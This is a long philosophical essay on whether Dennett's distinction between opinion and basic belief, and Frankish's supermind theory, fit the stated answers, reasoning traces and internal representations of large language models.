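# Opinion and basic belief in two-level theories of mind, applied to language models

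## Two kinds of belief, and the parts of a language model they might match

Two-level theories of mind hold that people have two kinds of belief. According to these theories, people share the first kind, basic belief, with other animals. It needs no words, comes in degrees, forms without deliberate choice and shows in what a creature is disposed to do. On top of basic belief, people who have learned a language can commit themselves to the truth of sentences. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who gave the distinction its best-known form in the 1970s, called such a commitment an opinion. The British philosopher Keith Frankish later built a theory of the mind around the distinction.

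The distinction between opinion and basic belief has a new use in describing large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model can write sentences on almost any subject, and researchers can often extract information about that subject from the numbers the model computes as it writes. The sentences may be something like opinions, and the numbers something like basic beliefs. Whether this is right depends on how the two kinds of belief are defined, and the philosophers who drew the distinction did not all define them the same way.

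### The Balzac sentence

In Chekhov's play *Three Sisters*, the army doctor Tchebutykin is reading a newspaper when he mutters, "Balzac was married in Berditchev". He says he must make a note of it, and Irina, one of the sisters, repeats the sentence. In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett asked whether either of them believed it. He could answer only for himself. He had never forgotten the sentence, and "without much conviction" he would bet on its truth if the stakes were right, for instance on a quiz show. He found this state radically unlike his perceptual belief at that moment about what was in front of him, which was "utterly unformulated into sentences". Frankish quotes the passage in *What are large language models doing?* (2024) and uses the same wedding as a test for ChatGPT.

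The sentence is true (the town is now Berdychiv, in Ukraine), but a person can accept it as true without knowing who Balzac was or where the town is. Frankish adds his own example, "Quarks have half-integer spin". He could give only the vaguest explanation of what that means, yet he thinks it expresses a truth and would say it if someone asked him for a fact about quarks.

Suppose an animal has had nothing to drink all day and can see a pool. An observer who credits it with a desire to drink and a belief that there is water over there can predict that it will head for the pool, or that it will keep away if it also believes a predator is waiting. The observer doesn't need to assume that the animal has words. Dennett called this way of predicting behavior the intentional stance. The observer asks what it would be rational for the creature to do, given what it ought to believe and want, and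 predicts that it will do that.

A belief that doesn't depend on words has imprecise content. Dennett allowed that we may treat even a thermostat as wanting to keep something steady and as acting when it believes the state is wrong. But a thermostat cannot tell rooms and temperatures from other things, so, as Frankish puts Dennett's point, we can credit it at most with the belief that something is too something. An animal's behaviour is far richer and justifies far more specific descriptions, though still no more detailed than the behaviour warrants. A sentence, by contrast, has definite content even if the person repeating it doesn't grasp that content.

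Basic belief also includes beliefs people have never thought about. In *Two Contrasts* (1991), Dennett described the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs as a craft that people are good at without having a theory of what goes on in anyone's head. Lecture notes on that essay, *Dennett's Response to Eliminativism*, give the example of John, who believes that sheep do not dissolve in water although he has never thought about it. If someone asks him whether sheep are mammals and he says yes, he now has an explicit belief, an opinion in Dennett's sense, that he did not have before. Questioning a language model may also produce something new, so its reply is not necessarily a report of what the model believed all along.

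### Assent, opinion and acceptance

Dennett took much of this from the Canadian philosopher Ronald de Sousa, whose 1971 paper *How to Give a Piece of Your Mind* examined how confidence, which varies, relates to assent, which does not. As Olsen (2014) explains in *Would You Believe That?*, a thesis on belief and interpretation, de Sousa modelled the underlying dispositional beliefs as credences, or degrees of confidence from 0 to 1, so a person who gives a claim a credence of 0.8 gives its denial 0.2. A person assents by weighing these beliefs and then taking the claim as true outright, with no degree attached. De Sousa described this act as a bet on truth, which stays the same once placed even as the bettor's confidence rises and falls.

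Treating assent as just high credence causes a problem when we combine claims. Suppose a historian writes a book of 100 independent claims and gives each a credence of 0.99. Her credence that all of them are true should then be 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so she should think the book probably contains a mistake. Yet she asserts every claim in it, and a critic who finds one of them false has shown that she was wrong. Philosophers call a version of this puzzle the preface paradox. One natural response is that credences follow the rules of probability while flat-out commitments follow the rules of logic, so someone who commits to each of several claims is committed to all of them together.

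De Sousa also used the split to explain inconsistency. On Olsen's reading, a person can have some dispositions that fit a claim and others that fit its denial, as long as the two never come to mind together. When they do, we expect the person to assent to one or the other, or at least to admit the contradiction. De Sousa thought that observers may describe the beliefs of animals and infants in whatever way best explains their behavior, because such creatures "do not have specific belief."

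Dennett introduced the name "opinion" for the state that an act of assent leaves behind, complaining that de Sousa had a word only for the act. He also made sentences the object of the attitude. Once people have a language, he wrote, there are "all these sentences lying around", and people have to sort them into the true and the false. He described how this sorting feels from within, saying that deliberation rarely ends in a proof and instead ends when "we take a look at the pros and cons, and leap" (quoted by Olsen).

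The leap can commit a speaker to more than her evidence supports. Olsen's example is someone who guesses the time from the position of the sun. The guesser has a trained but wordless sense of how late in the day it is. To tell anyone else, she has to name an hour and perhaps a minute, which is more exact than her sense of the time.

*Clark sobre creencias y opiniones* (Venturelli, 2005) summarises Dennett's view of how the two kinds of belief relate to behaviour. A person's behaviour automatically fits her basic beliefs, because observers determine what those beliefs are by looking at her behaviour. Her opinions are only indirectly connected with what she does, so the two can conflict. Toribio's review of Frankish's *Mind and Supermind* explains that Dennett held that weakness of will depends on the possibility of such a conflict, between the beliefs that a pattern of action implies and the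 beliefs that the person endorses in words. An animal that endorses nothing in words cannot have this kind of conflict.

By 1991 Dennett had turned the distinction into a prediction about psychology. Frankish's *Mind and Supermind* (2004) quotes his "hunch" that an architecture good enough for "animal beliefs" would need substantial additions before it could handle opinions. He expected language to supply these additions. In Dennett's later work, as Venturelli describes it, people use words to label their experiences. Labels are simple and fixed, so they are easy to recognise and combine, and the mind can then work on them as a new set of objects.

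Andy Clark, a philosopher of cognitive science, objected in *Belief, opinion and consciousness* (1990) that appealing to language alone "mistakes a cognitive effect for a cognitive cause". He wanted a deeper fact about how a mind is built that would explain why people can use language as they do. He and the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith later proposed that a true believer has an internal organisation that gradually redescribes information held in special-purpose mechanisms, so that the rest of the mind can use it. Venturelli thinks Clark misses part of Dennett's purpose, which was to keep the theory of what mental states are about separate from the theory of consciousness. That may be so, but the objection still has force. If Clark is right, fluent sentences are weak evidence that a system is a true believer, and we have to look at the internal organisation that produces them.

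The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen reached a similar distinction by different reasoning. Cohen (1995), in *Belief, acceptance and knowledge*, wrote that recent philosophy had largely ignored the difference between believing a claim and accepting it. His *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) defines believing a claim as being disposed normally to feel that it is true when one considers the matter. To accept a claim is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise in deciding what to think or do, whether or not one feels it to be true. People can choose such a policy, but feelings of truth arise involuntarily. For example, a defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent, and prepare the whole case on that basis, while feeling fairly sure that he is guilty.

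Acceptance is therefore not the same as opinion, although writers often mention them together. For Dennett, an opinion is a commitment to the truth of a sentence, and it belongs mainly to talk, such as on a quiz show or at the dinner table. Acceptance, in Cohen's sense, need not involve any view about truth and belongs mainly to reasoning. They also differ on the lower level, where Dennett defines basic belief by what a creature is disposed to do and Cohen defines belief by what a person is disposed to feel. This difference is easy to overlook in humans, because feeling and doing mostly go together. It matters a good deal for language models, because researchers can test what a model does across thousands of situations but have no agreed test for whether it feels anything.

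Frankish complains that Dennett treats opinion as a "side-show", with no direct part in reasoning or the guidance of action. He takes from Cohen the idea that explicit commitments work as premises. He calls these commitments premising policies and, as a kind of belief, superbeliefs. Some who agree with Frankish this far would not use the word "belief". According to *Belief and Knowledge*, a post on the Brains blog, a juror who weighs the evidence and makes up her mind that the defendant is guilty in many such cases ends up with an intention.

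### Features of the two levels

Put together, these writers separate the levels by the following features. No single one of them endorses every entry.

| Feature | Basic belief | Opinion or acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Needs none | Usually takes a sentence, or a claim the person could put into one |
| Degree | Graded: a credence from 0 to 1 | Flat-out: one has it or lacks it |
| How it forms | Involuntarily, from perception and experience | By an act: assent, or the choice of a premise |
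| Where it shows | In all behaviour | For Dennett, mainly in speech; for Cohen and Frankish, also in explicit reasoning and the action that follows from it |
| Content | As definite as the behaviour warrants | As definite as the sentence |
| Awareness | Works without it | Conscious, at least when the person forms or uses it |
| Who has it | Animals, infants, adults | People with a language |

Toribio doubts that the rows line up. She questions whether all conscious beliefs are flat-out and all non-conscious ones graded. A review of *Mind and Supermind* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* finds little reason to suppose that so many distinctions fall into two neatly separated psychological kinds. Everyday cases support the doubt. A weather forecaster who announces a 70 per cent chance of rain has made a considered public commitment, in words, to something graded. The thought that it is Tuesday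 can occur to someone in words they did not choose. Frankish replies that he is reconstructing ordinary talk about belief, which is untidy, and that some counterexamples are bound to remain.

That answer may be good enough for people, in whom the features at least tend to occur together. They may not occur together in a machine with a quite different history, so it is safer to treat each row as a separate test that a given part of a language model might pass or fail.

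### What there is to examine in a language model

A language model is a very long calculation on text. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, often dozens, and each layer combines and transforms them using fixed numbers called weights. The model then produces a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Developers set the weights in advance by training the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of writing, adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. Further training makes the replies closer to what users want. In a chat, as Frankish notes, the program feeds the whole conversation so far, up to a limit, back through the model at each turn.

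A *stated answer* is what the model says in its output when answering a question or acting on a task. If a user asks where Balzac was married, the model's stated answer might be "Berdychiv". A stated answer is public, verbal and usually unqualified. It is also over as soon as the model has produced it, whereas an opinion lasts. Dennett, for example, remembered the Balzac sentence for years. If a model has anything like an opinion, a single reply is at most an expression of it. The opinion itself would have to be something like a readiness, resting on the weights, to give the same answer in different words in another conversation.

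The probabilities behind an answer are graded, as credences are, but they also depend on how the answer could be worded. After the words "Balzac was married in", a model might divide its probability among "Berdychiv", "Ukraine", "1850" and "a", all of which could begin a true continuation. A low probability for "Berdychiv" would then reflect uncertainty about the wording more than uncertainty about where he married. A yes-or-no question removes most of this problem, though the probability still describes what the model will say next.

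A *reasoning trace* is the text that a model writes before its answer or action. Developers now train many models to write one, and it may run to many pages of trial steps and corrections. Some products show the trace to the user, and others hide it or show a summary. The model computes each new token from the text so far, including the trace, so the trace's contents can affect the answer. If a model writes "assume the client is innocent" and then builds a case on that assumption, the line closely resembles a premise in Cohen's sense. But it works as one only if the later steps rely on it, and the model might have given the same answer without it.

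*Activations* are the numbers that the model computes while it processes a particular text. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed. Each layer has a list of activations for each token, commonly several thousand numbers long. A single number may not mean anything on its own, since information tends to lie in patterns across many numbers. A pattern that carries information about something is an *internal representation*.

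To find one, researchers commonly use a *probe*, a small statistical model that they train to read a piece of information from the activations. Suppose they want to know whether a model's activations distinguish true sentences from false ones. They collect a thousand sentences, half of them true, run each through the model and record the activations at some chosen layer. Call one such list of numbers *h*. The simplest probe multiplies each number in *h* by a coefficient, adds up the results together with a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

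*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Here *w* is the list of coefficients and *b* the constant. The researchers adjust both until *p* is near 1 for the true sentences and near 0 for the false ones, then test the probe on sentences that weren't used to fit it. Guessing would get half of these right. If the probe gets 90 per cent right, the activations carry some information that correlates with truth. The correlation may exist only because the true sentences in the set were also the more familiar ones, so the choice of test sentences matters a lot. Even a probe that does track truth shows only that the information is present. Showing that the model uses it requires a further experiment, such as altering the activations and checking whether the output changes.

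A probe is a measuring instrument, and the number *p* is its output, not a belief of the model. The model's stated answers, reasoning traces and internal representations are the candidates for belief. Whether an internal representation could be a basic belief depends on what sort of thing a basic belief is. Frankish separates "deep" theories, on which a belief is an internal state that a system can call on in reasoning, from "shallow" ones, on which it is a disposition of the whole system. Dennett's theory is shallow, and Venturelli stresses that Dennett's distinction between belief and opinion concerns whole organisms and has no direct bearing on the mechanisms inside them. An internal representation could therefore be a basic belief on a deep theory, but on Dennett's it could at most help to produce the pattern of behaviour that constitutes the belief.

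There are therefore two questions to ask about a language model. The first is whether a stated answer, or a line in a reasoning trace, expresses a lasting commitment to a sentence or a lasting policy of using it as a premise. The second is whether any internal representation constitutes or sustains a wordless, graded, unchosen state that shows in everything the model does.

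## How explicit commitments rest on basic belief in people

In Dennett's account, opinions affect little except what people say. Frankish wanted them to serve as premises in reasoning and so change what people do. He therefore had to explain why making a commitment would lead anyone to act on it, since a commitment is only an undertaking to behave in a certain way, and people often break undertakings. Frankish answers that commitments influence action through basic belief. A person acts on a commitment because she believes that she has made it and wants to keep it. On this theory, explicit belief requires that belief and desire as well as a sentence the person is ready to repeat.

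### From premise to action

In *The premising machine*, Frankish (2004) stresses that accepting a claim, in Cohen's sense, means committing oneself to a policy of action. Dennett had also treated opinions as policies of a sort, but about what to say. In a premising policy, the action is mostly reasoning, done aloud, on paper or silently. People can adopt goals in a similar way, and Frankish regards these commitments as a second kind of desire.

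One of his examples concerns crackers that contain monosodium glutamate (MSG), a flavour enhancer that some people avoid. A fuller version might involve a woman who has made up her mind that MSG gives her headaches and has adopted the goal of avoiding it. At a party, she reads the ingredients on a packet of crackers. She tells herself, "These contain MSG," and then, "So I'd better not eat them." She puts the packet down.

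She adopted her policy before the party, perhaps after a bad evening. At the party she adds a new premise, draws a conclusion in inner speech and acts on it. Frankish (2013), in *Getting to the heart of the dual-systems distinction*, treats this kind of reasoning as something the person herself does, like singing, rather than a bodily process like pumping blood. It is an intentional action, so it responds to what she believes and wants.

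The mechanism he proposes is self-stimulation. When a person forms a sentence in inner speech, her language comprehension system gives it a meaning, which becomes available to many unconscious systems at once. A rehearsed statement may produce a belief, a question may prompt an answer, and an instruction may prompt a decision. The result can set off another sentence, so the reasoning proceeds in cycles. This would explain why explicit reasoning is slow, since every step takes a round of faster processing, and why it goes one step at a time, since a person can rehearse only one action at once. Frankish (1998) had already argued that actively forming beliefs typically involves operations on sentences, which gives language at least a limited part in thinking as well as in communication.

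### What the basic level contributes

Every step in the cracker example depends on basic beliefs and desires. First, the woman needs a motive for adopting the policy. She has one if she is fairly confident that MSG gives her headaches and wants to reason from truths. Other people accept claims for other reasons. *Superbelief and the supermind* (Frankish, 2004) also uses the example of the lawyer with a doubtful client, and calls her Ally. Her reasons for accepting that the client is innocent are professional, and she has no obligation to reason from that premise at home.

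Ally's acceptance is therefore not a superbelief. To superbelieve a claim, a person must accept it with high confidence because she takes it to be true, and must be ready to use it wherever it is relevant. Her motive for accepting the claim, which distinguishes her from Ally, belongs to the basic mind, and she may not be aware of it. Two lawyers could say the same sentence and reason from it in the same way all day even if only one of them believed it.

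Choosing a premise can sound like choosing what to believe, which many philosophers think nobody can do. In *Deciding to Believe Again* (2007), Frankish argues that people can form beliefs directly, by an act, and that this may allow them to believe at will in a weak sense. He argues that believing at will in a strong sense is impossible, and not just because of how human beings happen to be built. Ally's case makes some limit plausible, because a fee can persuade her to accept that her client is innocent but gives her no reason to think that he is.

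On Frankish's account, the woman at the party must have the basic belief that she has committed herself to a policy of avoiding MSG, because a policy she has completely lost track of cannot guide her. She must also recognise that "I'd better not eat them" follows from her premises. Frankish holds that people rely here on their beliefs about which sequences of thought are acceptable. These beliefs can't all be explicit premises. If she needed another premise to license the step to her conclusion, she would need yet another to license the use of that one, and so on, so she would never reach the conclusion.

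Lastly, she has to want to keep to her policies. Some invented numbers show how this desire combines with the belief that she has made the commitment. Suppose that eating the crackers is worth 2 to her, that breaking a commitment costs her 5, and that she has a credence of 0.95 that her commitments rule the crackers out. (The sum leaves out the headache, so that only the commitment counts against eating.) The expected value of eating is

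2 − (0.95 × 5) = −2.75

Leaving the crackers alone is worth 0, so she doesn't eat them. Suppose she has half forgotten what she resolved, and her credence falls to 0.2. Eating is then worth 2 − (0.2 × 5) = 1, so she eats. Or suppose she remembers, but after a long day, breaking a commitment carries a penalty of only 1 for her. Eating is then worth 2 − (0.95 × 1) = 1.05, so she eats. She hasn't changed her mind about MSG in either case.

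In Frankish's terms, basic beliefs and desires realise premising policies. Someone has a policy because she has suitable basic attitudes towards it, much as a club has a rule because its members have suitable attitudes towards the rule. A person's premising policies together form her supermind. The brain's machinery underlies the basic mind, and the theory takes no position on how that machinery works. Frankish kept the general picture in *Toward dual-process theory 3.0* (2023), which proposes that fast, automatic thinking both starts and sustains slow, reflective thinking.

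Basic beliefs are dispositions of the whole person, so entangled with one another and with her desires that it makes little sense to count them. Superbeliefs are separate items that she can adopt, drop, or leave out of a particular piece of reasoning. Some philosophers have worried that everyday talk of belief requires such separate items in the brain, and that neuroscientists might not find them. On Frankish's theory, neuroscientists don't need to find them, because superbeliefs are commitments, and a brain with no sentence-like parts could still sustain them.

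He also has an unusual account of the authority with which people say things like "I believe that MSG is bad for me". He argues that they have special authority only about their superbeliefs, and that it comes mainly from control. When the woman says the sentence, she commits herself to the claim again, and her words have the authority of a sincere promise more than that of an accurate report. She has no such authority about her basic beliefs, which a friend who has watched her at parties may know better than she does.

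### Degrees of confidence and flat-out commitment

Both levels are supposed to guide action, but Bayesian decision theory has no role for flat-out belief. According to the theory, a person should multiply the value of each possible outcome by their credence that it will happen, add up the results, and choose the action with the highest total, as in the crackers example. In *Partial Belief and Flat-out Belief* (2009), Frankish calls this puzzle the Bayesian challenge, a phrase he takes from the philosopher Mark Kaplan. The challenge is especially hard for philosophers who, like Dennett, attribute beliefs to people by asking what would make the best sense of their behaviour. If credences and desires already make complete sense of an action, flat-out belief seems to have nothing left to explain.

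The puzzle would disappear if a flat-out belief were just a high credence. That credence can't be 1. Frankish believes that his grandmother's birthday was 3 August, but he isn't certain, since he may have misremembered. Someone with a credence of 1 should be willing to stake her house on the date to win a penny. On a more modest view, belief is confidence above some threshold below 1. James Hawthorne (2009), in *The Lockean Thesis and the Logic of Belief*, works out a logic for this view and suggests that the threshold may vary with the subject or the conversation.

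The threshold view runs into the trouble that the historian had with her 100 claims, and it takes far fewer than 100 to cause it. Suppose a woman is planning a journey and gives a credence of 0.9 to each of seven independent claims: that the taxi will come, that the flight will leave on time, that the hotel has kept her booking, and four more of the same sort. Her credence that all seven are true should be

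0.9^7 ≈ 0.48

With six claims, her joint credence would still be just above a half, at 0.53. With seven, she should think it slightly more likely than not that something will go wrong. If the seven claims were not independent, her joint credence could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on how they were connected.

Suppose instead that she accepts all seven. She may then use them together as premises and conclude that she will be at the hotel in time for dinner, without allowing for the chance that one of them is false. On the threshold view, if a credence of 0.9 is enough for belief, she believes each of the seven claims but does not believe that they are all true. Raising the threshold doesn't remove the difficulty, because a large enough lottery recreates it at any threshold below 1. With a threshold of 0.9, a fair lottery with eleven tickets and one winner is large enough. Her credence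 that any particular ticket will lose is 10/11, or about 0.91, so she would believe of every ticket that it will lose while knowing that one will win.

Accepting the seven claims is riskier than weighing them, but it saves a lot of work. Seven claims can be true or false in 2^7 = 128 combinations, and she would need 127 separate numbers to track how likely each combination is without assuming that the claims are independent. If she accepts the claims as premises, she only has to keep track of seven sentences. She can still be cautious by accepting a claim that states a probability, as the weather forecaster did. As Frankish points out, the percentage is then part of what she believes, and her attitude to the claim has no degrees.

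That suggests reversing the reduction and treating every credence as a flat-out belief about probability. Frankish rejects this because children and animals are more confident of some things than of others, although they have no concept of probability. He also rejects the philosopher Gilbert Harman's proposal that degrees of belief measure how hard it would be to give up a flat-out belief. Someone can have a credence below a half that it will rain tomorrow without believing flat-out that it will, so her credence can't measure how hard that belief would be to give up.

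The argument about animals is weaker than it looks. In the post *Belief and Knowledge*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers points to extensive evidence that almost all the animals scientists have studied represent likelihoods in a rough, continuous format, much as they represent sizes. He concludes that there are no credences, only beliefs and judgements with likelihoods built into their content. If he is right, the lower level is graded, but not for the reason Frankish gives. The arithmetic of the seven claims would stay the same, and the woman would still need a way to get from likelihoods to premises.

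Frankish answers the Bayesian challenge by arguing that flat-out belief affects action through credences. The woman at the party acts on her superbelief about MSG, and also on her high credence that she has a policy and her strong desire to keep it. He denies that these explanations compete, because they describe the same action at different levels of organisation. This answer seems right as far as it goes, since it explains how a flat-out commitment can affect a decision without breaking the Bayesian rules.

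Frankish's account does not solve the problem of combining beliefs. In his review of *Mind and Supermind* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Dominic Murphy notes that Frankish requires high confidence for superbelief. The traveller may then superbelieve each of her seven claims and reason correctly to their conjunction, but have too little confidence in it for superbelief. Frankish accepts that we have to live with this tension, which he thinks reflects incompatible demands in our concept of rationality. Murphy replies that we might as well keep the graded concept of belief and drop the all-or-nothing one. But Frankish's main aim is to describe how people think, and people do combine their premises in this way and feel doubt afterwards. Credences alone would easily explain the doubt, but it would be hard to explain with them why people draw the conclusion confidently.

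### When people act against what they profess

On this theory, desires determine whether a commitment takes effect, so people can easily act against their words. Frankish's *Belief, willpower, and implicit bias* describes Jo, who sincerely says that black people are no less trustworthy than white people, but in many small ways behaves towards black people as if she assumed they were less trustworthy. Psychologists often attribute such behaviour to learned associations. Frankish thinks belief is often the better explanation, because arguments and evidence can change biased responses on tests, and everyday biased behaviour varies with a person's goals and background beliefs.

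In *Mind and Supermind* he would have said that Jo has two beliefs, an unconscious one that guides her unreflective behaviour and a conscious one that guides her planning. In the later essay he takes seriously the possibility that there are no conscious beliefs, only images of sentences in inner speech. Jo would then have only the biased belief. When she tells herself that race makes no difference to trustworthiness, her sentence would not be a belief and might not lead her to believe it. But by saying it she commits herself to its truth, and she naturally comes to believe that she has made this commitment. If she wants to stand by her commitments, this belief will correct her behaviour in much the same way as an unbiased belief would.

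Suppose Jo has to hire a builder. Peter, who is white, and Paul, who is black, both come highly recommended. Jo wants the more trustworthy of the two, and because she has the biased belief, that desire inclines her towards Peter. Her desire to honour her commitment inclines her to choose impartially, perhaps by tossing a coin. She will do so only if that desire is stronger than her desire for a trustworthy builder, which is itself reasonable. Frankish calls the desire to honour her commitment willpower, or strength of character.

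He predicts from this that experimenters should reduce the bias of people like Jo if they remind them of their reasons for the commitment, or suggest that integrity and self-discipline matter. Encouraging them to trust their gut feelings should increase it. These results might also fit a simpler explanation, that Jo wants other people to think her fair, because reminders about integrity might strengthen that wish too. A good test would therefore use choices that nobody else will see.

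Other conflicts between what people say and what they do have less to do with willpower. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, describes Ben, who hears that roadworks have closed the bridge he normally takes to work. He tells himself, and anyone who asks, that he will have to go the long way round, but he then sets off driving towards the bridge and allows no extra time. Ben has no desire that opposes his commitment. On Frankish's theory, the commitment most likely doesn't come to mind while he is driving, as with the half-forgotten resolution about crackers. Jo, by contrast, remembers her principle but may still fail to act on it.

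Marley-Payne uses such cases against philosophers who hold that people believe what they say rather than what their actions suggest. Those philosophers often argue that only the states behind our words respond to evidence well enough to count as beliefs. He replies with the example of a baseball fielder who sees the ball leave the bat and can't say where it will land, yet runs to the right spot. The fielder's movements respond to what he sees, while his words respond only if someone tells him the answer. Marley-Payne concludes that the states that guide our actions are our beliefs. Frankish can accept the example without accepting the conclusion, since his theory doesn't require him to choose between what people say and what they do. But on his theory, the question "What does Jo really believe?" may have no single answer.

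A conflict between the levels need not be permanent. Someone who keeps reasoning from a premise may gradually acquire habits that fit it, until she has a basic belief with the same content. The conflict also need not involve irrationality at the lower level. Daniel Hutto, in a 2007 review in *Mind*, draws this point from Frankish's treatment of weakness of will and self-deception. A weak-willed person has a basic desire that is stronger than her basic desire to keep to a policy. Someone who deceives herself wants to be spared some truth more than she wants to weigh the evidence fairly. Both do what they most want to do, given their basic beliefs, even though they go back on a commitment.

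### What the upper level adds

Critics have asked whether the supermind explains anything. Clark raised the question fourteen years before Frankish's book, in *Belief, opinion and consciousness*, where he criticized Dennett and the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. Smolensky had proposed that people sometimes use a special device, the Conscious Rule Interpreter, to handle rules and data in a public code. Clark thought Dennett and Smolensky had each added a top-level processor, which he called "explanatorily hollow", mainly to reassure those who want human thought to look like logic.

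Frankish's account of what the supermind is for is a partial reply. Frankish describes it as a slow but flexible system that takes over when faster basic processes fail to produce a solution. Because people control their explicit reasoning, they can reflect on their methods and improve them. A woman who can't see at a glance whether she can afford a house can write down her income and costs and work it out, and she can learn a better way of doing the sum. Here the added level changes what she can do. But Clark also asked what makes the added level possible, and the theory leaves that question mostly open. Murphy complains that Frankish has no theory of how a creature with only a basic mind acquires a supermind.

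Carruthers shares most of Frankish's premises, including that explicit reasoning is something people do, largely by producing images of sentences, but he reaches a more radical conclusion. He argues that such an image affects behaviour only indirectly, by leading people to form new unconscious beliefs and desires, which then do everything we expected conscious beliefs to do. If he is right, people have only one set of beliefs and desires, even though there are two kinds of activity in the mind. The post *System 2 reasoning (and a word about mindwandering)* makes the related point that people who have learned a valid method, and remember it when they reflect, will reason correctly without any conscious attitudes.

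Frankish replied in the journal *Mind & Society* that the second set exists, but that its members are virtual attitudes, partly realised in attitudes of the first kind. The idea comes from computing, where a program can make a computer behave like a different one, with its own memory and instructions, although there is only one physical machine. We can say both that the second computer is at work and that the first one is. In the same way, the woman's superbelief about MSG exists because she has made a commitment, believes that she has made it and is disposed to honour it. This answers the charge that superbeliefs do nothing, since we can predict what she will do by citing hers. It doesn't support the idea of a store of conscious beliefs that act on their own, and in his essay on implicit bias Frankish thinks there is a good chance that no such store exists.

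Carruthers also argues, in *Belief and Knowledge*, that the juror who has made up her mind that the defendant is guilty is not in a state that should be called a belief. He accepts Frankish's description of her state as a commitment to think, reason and act on that assumption, but he classes such a commitment as an intention. If a belief doesn't match the facts, the belief is at fault, whereas someone who fails to carry out an intention has to correct her actions. The juror may also act because she remembers having made up her mind, concludes that she believes the defendant is guilty, and wants to be consistent. Carruthers points out that this conclusion is a real belief but has the wrong content, since it is about her own mind and not about the defendant.

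Frankish calls the commitment a belief, with some reason. The juror made her commitment because of the evidence, and if she learns that the defendant was abroad on the night of the crime, she should give it up. An ordinary intention, such as an intention to take up running, doesn't depend in this way on whether a claim is true. Frankish himself has said that it doesn't much matter whether a given state is called a belief. For anyone studying a new kind of system, the choice of word matters less than the parts of the process on which he and Carruthers agree: the commitment, the memory of having made it and the motive for keeping it.

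Murphy doubts that everyday belief divides along the lines Frankish draws. He says he can feel his confidence in a claim fall as he hears evidence against it and rise again as he thinks of a rebuttal, so some conscious belief seems to come in degrees. People also attribute unconscious beliefs to one another without mentioning any degree. Frankish has answered another critic, who also thought that conscious beliefs come in degrees, by distinguishing two ways a belief might be graded. A superbelief may come with a degree of confidence, but the person either has or has not accepted the claim. A credence consists only in a degree of confidence. Frankish adds that the features of each level don't have to go together, though he thinks they happen to do so in people because dispositions have one set of features and policies have another. The same answer would cover Murphy's rising and falling confidence,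 but it makes the grouping of features a fact about human beings that need not hold elsewhere.

The relation between the levels is the weakest part of the theory. Murphy and Toribio complain that Frankish never properly explains what he means by saying that one level realises the other, and Murphy asks why the two minds could not be separate systems with separate bases in the brain. The case of Jo gives part of an answer. If her two minds were separate, something would have to determine which prevails when they conflict, whereas on Frankish's theory the strength of her desires determines this.

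Hutto thinks that Frankish must treat basic beliefs as real internal states with real content, which is more than Frankish wants to do. On Frankish's modest account, basic beliefs are just dispositions that we describe in the language of belief, and he treats this account as detachable from the rest of his theory. But there would be no supermind unless the basic mind contained beliefs about the person's own policies. These are beliefs about her own states of mind, which is a lot to expect of a level of mind that people share with animals.

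Frankish could say that a belief about one's own commitments is also a disposition, but then he would have to distinguish it from a mere habit of acting as the policy requires. A habit of avoiding MSG would make the woman leave the crackers alone. If she believes she has resolved to avoid it, she will also feel caught out when a friend sees her with the packet, make excuses, and perhaps decide out loud to give up the resolution. Someone who shows this wider pattern has more than a habit, whether or not the pattern amounts to the real internal states Hutto has in mind.

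### What a system with both levels needs

Nothing in the theory restricts it to human beings. Any system with both levels would have to meet these conditions:

1. It has basic beliefs and desires, which guide its behaviour without the help of words.
2. It can adopt a claim as a premise by some act, typically by using a sentence, and can bring the premise to mind again later.
3. It has a basic belief that it has made this commitment, and some grasp of what the commitment requires.
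4. It wants to keep its commitments, strongly enough to do so at least some of the time when it also wants something else.
5. Its later reasoning depends on the premise, and its conclusions can change what it does as well as what it says.
6. To have a superbelief and not just an acceptance like Ally's, it must have adopted the premise because it took the claim to be true, and it must be ready to use the premise wherever it is relevant.

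## The view that models have the upper level without the lower

Frankish thinks that language models have the sentences an explicit reasoner works with but lack nearly everything that would give those sentences a use. He presented this view at a workshop in Riverside, California, in May 2023 and published it the next year in *What are large language models doing?* Dennett died before he could read the final version, but he had approved of its line of argument.

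The question in the title is about reasons. People usually produce sentences because they want something and believe that these words will help them get it, whereas a printer has no reason for producing them. Frankish asks whether a chatbot has reasons as people do and, if so, what it believes and wants. He decides to be as generous to the models as he can, so that if they turn out to have little in the way of a mind even on the theory that most favours them, nobody can object that his standard was too strict.

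### Predicting a system from its reasons

The generous theory is shallow, meaning it sets no conditions on what goes on inside a system. Frankish also thinks a shallow theory fits our everyday practice, since we predict what other people will do without knowing what goes on inside their brains. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) have since given another reason for starting with behaviour, arguing that the methods researchers use to look for beliefs inside language models are too fragile to settle whether the models have any.

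He adopts Dennett's theory in particular. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance towards an alarm clock works out from its materials and the laws of physics how its parts will move. Someone who takes the design stance assumes the clock works as its makers intended, and only has to look at where the alarm hand points. Neither stance helps much against a chess computer. A player can't trace the electronics, and knowing that the computer was built to play chess doesn't tell her which move comes next. She has to take the intentional stance, as with the thirsty animal, and ask what the computer is trying to do and how it sees the position.

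In Dennett's method, the observer first credits the system with the truths that matter to its interests and that it has had a chance to learn. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a lie it was told, and that explanation will itself consist mainly of true beliefs. The observer then adds the desires the system ought to have and predicts its behavior. If the method gives many reliable predictions, Dennett considers the system "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

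This test is liberal. Dennett applied the strategy to clams, and he cited an electrician who explained that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground. Frankish therefore stresses two restrictions that Dennett placed on the strategy. We should take the intentional stance only when it gives us predictions we couldn't feasibly get from physics or design, and we should never attribute beliefs more specific than the predictions require.

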